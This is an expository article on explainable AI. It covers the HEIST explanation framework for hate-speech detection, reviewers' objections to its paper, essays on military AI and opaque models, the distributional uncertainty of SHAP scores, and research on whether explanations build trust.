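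- *Justification-based:* "The post has a red flag because its offensive-language score is 0.6, which is above 0.5, and because it targets a person or group (rule r1)."
- *Counterfactual:* "The post would not have a red flag if it did not target anyone. It would still have an orange one."

The counterfactual is more useful to an author who wants to rewrite the post, while the justification is more useful to one who thinks the system misread it. But several counterfactuals are usually true at once. This post would also lose its red flag if the score were 0.5 or lower, and an author told only about the target wouldn't learn this. Teze and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

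Both explanations stop at the classifier's score. Rule r1 shows why a score of 0.6 leads to a red flag, but no rule shows why the post scored 0.6 rather than 0.4, which is probably what most authors would dispute. For that, the user has to ask for a data-driven explanation. Teze and colleagues suggest using LIME, a widely used tool that builds a simpler approximation of an opaque model and shows which words mattered most. A statistical explanation could then add how often the classifier was right about posts containing those words. This may help the author argue that the classifier treats a word wrongly, but the list of words comes from the approximation, not from the classifier's own calculation. HEIST therefore leaves the model opaque, though it clearly separates the model's score from the reasoning that is written as rules.

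The contrastive style has a more serious problem. In the paper's example, the system flags John as a suspected hater, and the explanation given is "user John is a hater because user Paul is similar to John", where Paul is a hater too. But when Teze and colleagues combine this explanation with a justification, it shows that the suspicion rests on r7 and r8, not on John's resemblance to Paul. The explanation would therefore mislead John about what to contest. It also offers little contrast, since the answer is "yes" for both men.

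Seven styles make 21 possible pairs. The researchers describe three ways to combine two styles: present two explanations side by side, use the output of one as the input of the other, or design a special combination. In the second case, the order often matters. For example, it makes sense to forecast how a post will spread and then calculate statistics from the forecast, but not the other way round.

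### How the researchers evaluated the design

Teze and colleagues worked out on paper which explanations the system could produce. Of the 35 combinations of a single style with a single source, they judge 26 possible and seven impossible, and leave two undecided. Of the 21 pairs of styles, 19 work with at least one source. Data-driven explanations and simulations cannot feed into each other, and the pairing of justifications with simulations is left undecided. These results follow from the definitions of the styles and do not show whether the explanations would be accurate or helpful.

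The rest of the evaluation consists of two worked examples, the one on hate speech and an extension to cyberbullying. The extension adds three rules. The first makes a person a suspected victim of bullying if someone posts offensive language about them. The second does the same if a post that targets them has a hate-speech flag of any colour, which brings back the loop. If Diego posts birthday wishes to a friend, r5 flags the post because of who he is, and the friend may become a suspected victim of bullying. The third rule covers fake news about a person from a fake profile.

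Neither example includes a test on real posts, so there are no figures for how often NETDER-HS would flag harmless posts or miss hateful ones. The public code for HEIST is a set of templates for programmers, not a runnable program. It supports only the simplest way of combining styles, which is to show separate explanations side by side.

### What the reviewers objected to

The journal *Semantic Web* publishes its reviews, which show how the paper changed. In April 2022 an anonymous reviewer of Teze and colleagues' first submission questioned its originality, since Chari and colleagues had already published an ontology of explanation types for users. The reviewer also found the cybersecurity example thin and could not tell how to test the code. In May a second reviewer praised the presentation but had "one big concern", the evaluation. This reviewer wanted experts in explainable AI (XAI),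 which studies how to make the reasons for AI outputs understandable, to assess the method, and wanted the paper to measure the quality of the explanations and their effect on what users do.

The first reviewer also complained that the paper did not properly describe the results of a "user study" on combining explanations, or what its participants had wanted. The accepted paper presents the table of combinations as a "preliminary analytical study" by the researchers and reports no participants. The reviewer may have misread an analysis as an experiment.

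For the second version, Teze and colleagues added the cyberbullying example and gave more attention to the software. The second reviewer was satisfied, but the first still doubted that applying known explanation types to cybersecurity was novel enough, asked for a proper discussion of shortcomings, and wondered whether the software would work with OWL, a widely used ontology language. In the final paper's section on limitations, the researchers acknowledge that their code grew out of work on Datalog± and that they need experience with other languages. They also distinguish their work from that of Chari and colleagues, who describe explanations more abstractly, while HEIST builds them from the rules and data of a particular system. The first reviewer accepted the next version, which Teze and colleagues submitted in November 2022.

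The final paper does not include the requested evaluation with experts and users. It cites the three studies that the second reviewer had recommended as models, but leaves such work for the future. Two 2024 studies, neither of which used HEIST, show that such an evaluation would be feasible. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues) tested explanations with real content moderators and found that structured ones made them faster. *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer), from Martínez's own institute, studied whether three ways of presenting explanations could change people's views of misogynistic and racist sentences.

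The final version of the paper by Teze and colleagues appeared in *Semantic Web* in October 2024. It reports no deployment and lists testing in real-world applications as future work. A 2025 paper by Martínez, Simari and others, listed on Simari's home page, addresses the separate problem of how to evaluate the capabilities of AI systems.

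## Why explanation matters, and how far it can be trusted

HEIST offers seven styles of explanation, but its designers have not yet tested whether the explanations help anyone. The reasons for wanting explanations come from other texts, most of which Martínez co-wrote. These texts concern decisions that can do serious harm, from defending computer networks to using weapons.

### Who needs the reasons

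Suppose a security analyst asks a program for all suspicious login attempts in the last twelve hours, a sample question from the 2021 cybersecurity report by Paredes and colleagues, including Martínez. The program returns forty names. The analyst has little time, and an attacker may have planted evidence that points to an innocent person. If the program gives no reasons, she can only accept or ignore the list. If it shows that it listed one name because of a single record from a poor source, she can remove that name and tell the program to rank the source lower. Paredes and colleagues want people and programs to work together in this way.

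In her talk on HEIST, Martínez applied the argument to social platforms, where people hide behind several identities and spread fake news. The abstract on IIIA-CSIC's website calls such systems "explainable by design", meaning engineers plan for explanations from the start. Its opening sentences match the abstract of the 2021 report almost word for word, so the position they express is not hers alone.

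Martínez and Ricardo Rodríguez, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, give responsibility more attention in *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos*, an undated essay on military AI. They call for a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. They ask who should answer for it if a design error makes such a weapon kill the wrong person: the mission's commander, the operator who switched it on, or the programmer. They do not settle the question. They want the ban to come before anyone can build these weapons, so that no country can claim a right to them on the grounds that it tested one first, as five countries did with nuclear weapons.

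The essay then turns to opaque models in civilian life, which some scientists consider the more urgent problem. Martínez and Rodríguez write that biased data produce biased decisions and that opacity makes a system hard to understand and audit. As an example of biased data, they cite a 1991 study in which researchers asked the families of 987 dead people whether their relative had been left-handed. The left-handers had apparently died nine years younger. The sample turned out to be biased, but an insurer who believed the result would have charged left-handed customers far more for life insurance.

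An explanation would have helped those customers only partly. "Your premium is higher because you are left-handed" gives them a reason to dispute, but someone would still have to examine the data to find out that the sample was bad.

Martínez and Rodríguez doubt that companies can solve the problem of opacity by publishing their data or code, because many systems are too complex for anyone to examine thoroughly. As an alternative, they mention research on systems that justify their own decisions. But one of their examples, the "black box" that American courts use in parole decisions, suggests that publication sometimes matters a great deal. The best-known such program is COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. The philosopher Andrés Páez (2025), in *Transparencia, explicabilidad y confianza en los sistemas de aprendizaje automático*, distinguishes models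 that are too complex to follow from models that their owners keep secret, and classes COMPAS as secret.

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that this secrecy kept him from challenging his risk score. The state's supreme court rejected his argument in 2016, partly because COMPAS used only public data and data he had supplied, which he could have corrected. But even after correcting the data, he would not have known how much weight each item had in his score. Páez points out that if officials know the weights, they can at least be held responsible for relying on them.

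Texts by Martínez alone are harder to find. *Inteligencia artificial y política* (2022), by Lazzarini, Quilici and colleagues, a book from Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, includes a chapter under her name only, on scientific development, AI and politics. *Gobernanza de la Inteligencia Artificial en beneficio de la Humanidad* (2024), the final report of the UN advisory body, is a collective text, so no particular sentence can be assumed to be hers, even though members took part in a personal capacity and not on behalf of their employers.

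### Why rules can be hard to understand too

Paredes and colleagues see advantages in both learned models and rules. Learned models handle certain tasks very effectively. Rules are easier to update and to combine with other knowledge, and a program can trace how it used them. Learned models are also easier to explain faithfully if each has only a narrow task, as in HEIST.

Paredes and colleagues warn that a system built on if-then rules isn't necessarily easy to explain. Many specialists in knowledge representation have considered explainability a feature that "comes built in", since people also reason with such rules. But two sets of rules can look alike and mean different things. If the bank has no record of a guarantor for Ana's loan, one program may conclude that she has none, while another treats the matter as unknown. Ana could misread the explanation if she did not know which convention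 applied.

The other difficulty is that an explanation can be too long. Each of a system's ten thousand rules may be clear, but if two hundred of them contribute to a refusal, few customers will read the whole explanation. Some researchers therefore offer several views of the reasoning, with more or less detail.

In the same report, Paredes and colleagues rated 17 explanation methods, for learned models as well as rule-based systems. Their ratings add up as follows:

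| Rating | Methods (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Explains individual outputs only | 10 |
| Explains the model as a whole only | 4 |
| Explains both, or unclear | 3 |
| Needs an expert user | 10 |
| Suits a novice | 7 |
| Compares the case with another one | 6 |
| Takes account of uncertainty | 10 |
| Has any of the other four desired properties | 0 |

Four of the methods use argumentation. The survey rates one of them, a model for choosing between options with several attributes, as suitable for novices, but the other three need an expert. Gerardo Simari, a co-author of the survey, helped develop one of those three, DeLP3E, which combines arguments with probabilities. So a system that reasons by weighing arguments may still produce explanations that most people can't use.

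These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not results from tests with users, and some of the zeros are debatable. For example, DeLP3E scores zero for awareness of inconsistency, even though argumentation exists largely to deal with conflicting information. That score makes sense if the rating covers only what the explanations show, but the report does not explain its criteria.

### How SHAP divides the credit

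One of the 17 methods, SHAP, is among the most popular ways to explain a learned model. It gives each *feature* of a case, such as an applicant's income, a score for its contribution to the output. Martínez later helped to examine how much these scores depend on assumptions about the rest of the population. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) studies models that output only 1 ("accept") or 0 ("reject") and whose features are also 1 or 0.

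SHAP adapts the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. For a feature *x*, the score is

SHAP(*x*) = sum over *S* of *c*(*S*) × [φ(*S* with *x*) − φ(*S*)]

*S* runs through every set of the other features, including the empty set. φ(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their values from this case and the rest vary as they do in the population. The weight *c*(*S*) is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *x*. The result is the average change in expected output when *x* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features.

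The paper has a small abstract example that can be restated as a loan decision. A bank accepts anyone with at most one of three warning signs: high debts, a missed payment and a job held for less than a year. Tomás has none, so the bank accepts him. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts, half have missed a payment and three quarters have a new job, and that these signs are independent.

Before we know anything about Tomás, his chance of acceptance is 37.5%. If we first learn that his job is not new, the chance rises to 75%, a gain of 0.375. If we already know only that his debts are low, or only that he has missed no payment, learning about the job raises the chance from 62.5% to 100%, also a gain of 0.375. If we learn about the job last, it adds nothing, because an applicant with two clean features is certain to be accepted. The job comes last in two of the six possible orders,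 so its score is (4 × 0.375 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.25.

Now change only the assumption about other applicants, so that a quarter of them have a new job:

| Applicants with a new job | Job | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The job falls from the most important feature to the least important, although neither Tomás nor the bank's rule has changed. SHAP is working correctly, because a steady job is more informative about Tomás if most applicants lack one. But a bank rarely knows the exact distribution of its applicants, and an applicant who is told "mainly because of your job" doesn't learn that the explanation depends on that distribution.

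### What happens when the population is uncertain

Cifuentes and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a range. For each feature, the analyst states an interval for the share of the population that has it, such as 25% to 75% for new jobs. SHAP then gives the lowest and highest scores possible within those intervals. A narrow range means the score is robust, while a range that runs from negative to positive means nobody can tell whether the feature helped or hurt.

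If the features are independent, the score is a polynomial in these shares, with no share raised to a power above one. Its highest and lowest values therefore lie at corners of the region, where every share is at one end of its interval. Checking every corner finds them, but there are 256 corners for eight features and more than a trillion for forty.

A program can compute ordinary SHAP scores in polynomial time for a decision tree and a known distribution. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold for some distribution in the region is NP-complete, even for decision trees, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

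The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about SHAP. The problem is to decide whether, in a network of points and lines, one can choose at most *k* points so that every line touches a chosen point. Cifuentes and colleagues build a model with a feature for each point, so that each corner of the region corresponds to a choice of points. Every line without a chosen point lowers the score a lot, and every chosen point lowers it a little. The score then reaches the threshold only if some choice of at most *k* points touches every line. They use similar arguments to show that deciding whether a feature's score can change sign or be zero is just as hard. Checking that one feature always outranks another is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether an exception exists is NP-complete.

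Their experiment used 20,640 records of Californian housing. They trained a decision tree on 70% of the data to predict whether house values were above average, and kept the rest for testing. The tree had eight features and was right 80% of the time. To imitate a lack of knowledge about the population, the researchers drew five samples of a given size and set the intervals from the variation among them. They then computed the SHAP scores of 20 randomly chosen records at all 256 corners.

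In one record, income and closeness to the ocean were clearly the two most important features, even with samples of 0.4% of the data. Their order was less certain, since income came first in four of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always came first, but the top three features could still change for four of the 20 records. With samples of 12.8%, the complete ranking could change for ten records, even though five such samples may cover more than half of the data.

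The ranking of the most important features was fairly stable, but the order further down was not. This is one dataset and one small model, and the assumption that features are independent is doubtful for houses, because latitude, longitude and distance from the ocean are correlated. The model was a decision tree, so an auditor could have followed its branches and seen exactly how it classified each record. The uncertainty came from how SHAP assigns credit, and a hybrid system that used SHAP to explain a classifier's score would have the same uncertainty. In cybersecurity, the population also keeps changing as attackers adapt, so the same decision could get a different explanation a month later.

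### Trust and auditing

Paredes and colleagues also expect explanations to increase users' trust, which is a common view. Páez cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, 73 of which mention transparency, and notes that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics connects transparency with trust. He objects that people assume this connection more often than they demonstrate it.

The experiments Páez reviews had conflicting results. In a study of 350 regular users of automated news services, transparency and explainability increased trust. Two studies of medical staff also found increased trust, along with more confirmation bias and overconfidence in the model. But Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2019 that faithful explanations reduced trust in highly accurate classifiers, and Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2020 that transparency could reduce trust in a text classifier, mostly when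 the classifier was right. Páez considers the negative evidence much more extensive and convincing.

This seriously weakens the claim that explanations make users trust a system. It also bears on whether explanations help people decide, since Páez cites evidence that users who report more trust and understanding do not necessarily perform better with the system's help. But less trust is sometimes the right result. The analyst who strikes a name off her list loses some confidence in the program and makes a better decision. She needs to rely on the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The 2020 result is worrying because trust fell in cases where it should not have.

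Explanations are useful for auditing whether or not they lead anyone to trust the system. For example, an auditor might find that a rule wrongly treats a single ban as "repeated". For auditing, an explanation has to be faithful to what the system did. A derivation from explicit rules is, provided that the auditor can read the rules and there aren't too many to handle.

For learned models, Páez's chapter weakens the case for auditing through explanations. He reports that researchers have deliberately fooled two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. An explanation can also reproduce all of a model's predictions while using completely different features. An auditor checking whether a classifier penalises a dialect could therefore receive a reassuring explanation even if the classifier does penalise it. It would be safer to test the classifier directly, with pairs of posts that differ only in dialect.

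Páez doesn't want to abandon explainable AI, and part of his argument favours explicit rules. He argues that to understand a decision, a person must be able to work out what would have happened if things had been different. LIME and SHAP show a few correlations around a single case, which is not enough. Each branch of a decision tree shows what would happen under different conditions, and rules can do the same. For example, Ana can see that the 40% rule would no longer apply if her debt payments fell to 39% of her income.

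The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would use only transparent models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Páez replies that the most accurate models are also the most opaque, so this policy could harm the people it is meant to protect. The accuracy lost by using a transparent model varies greatly from task to task. In Gould and Toni's experiments, decision trees nearly matched neural networks at predicting income but fell far behind on chess endgames.
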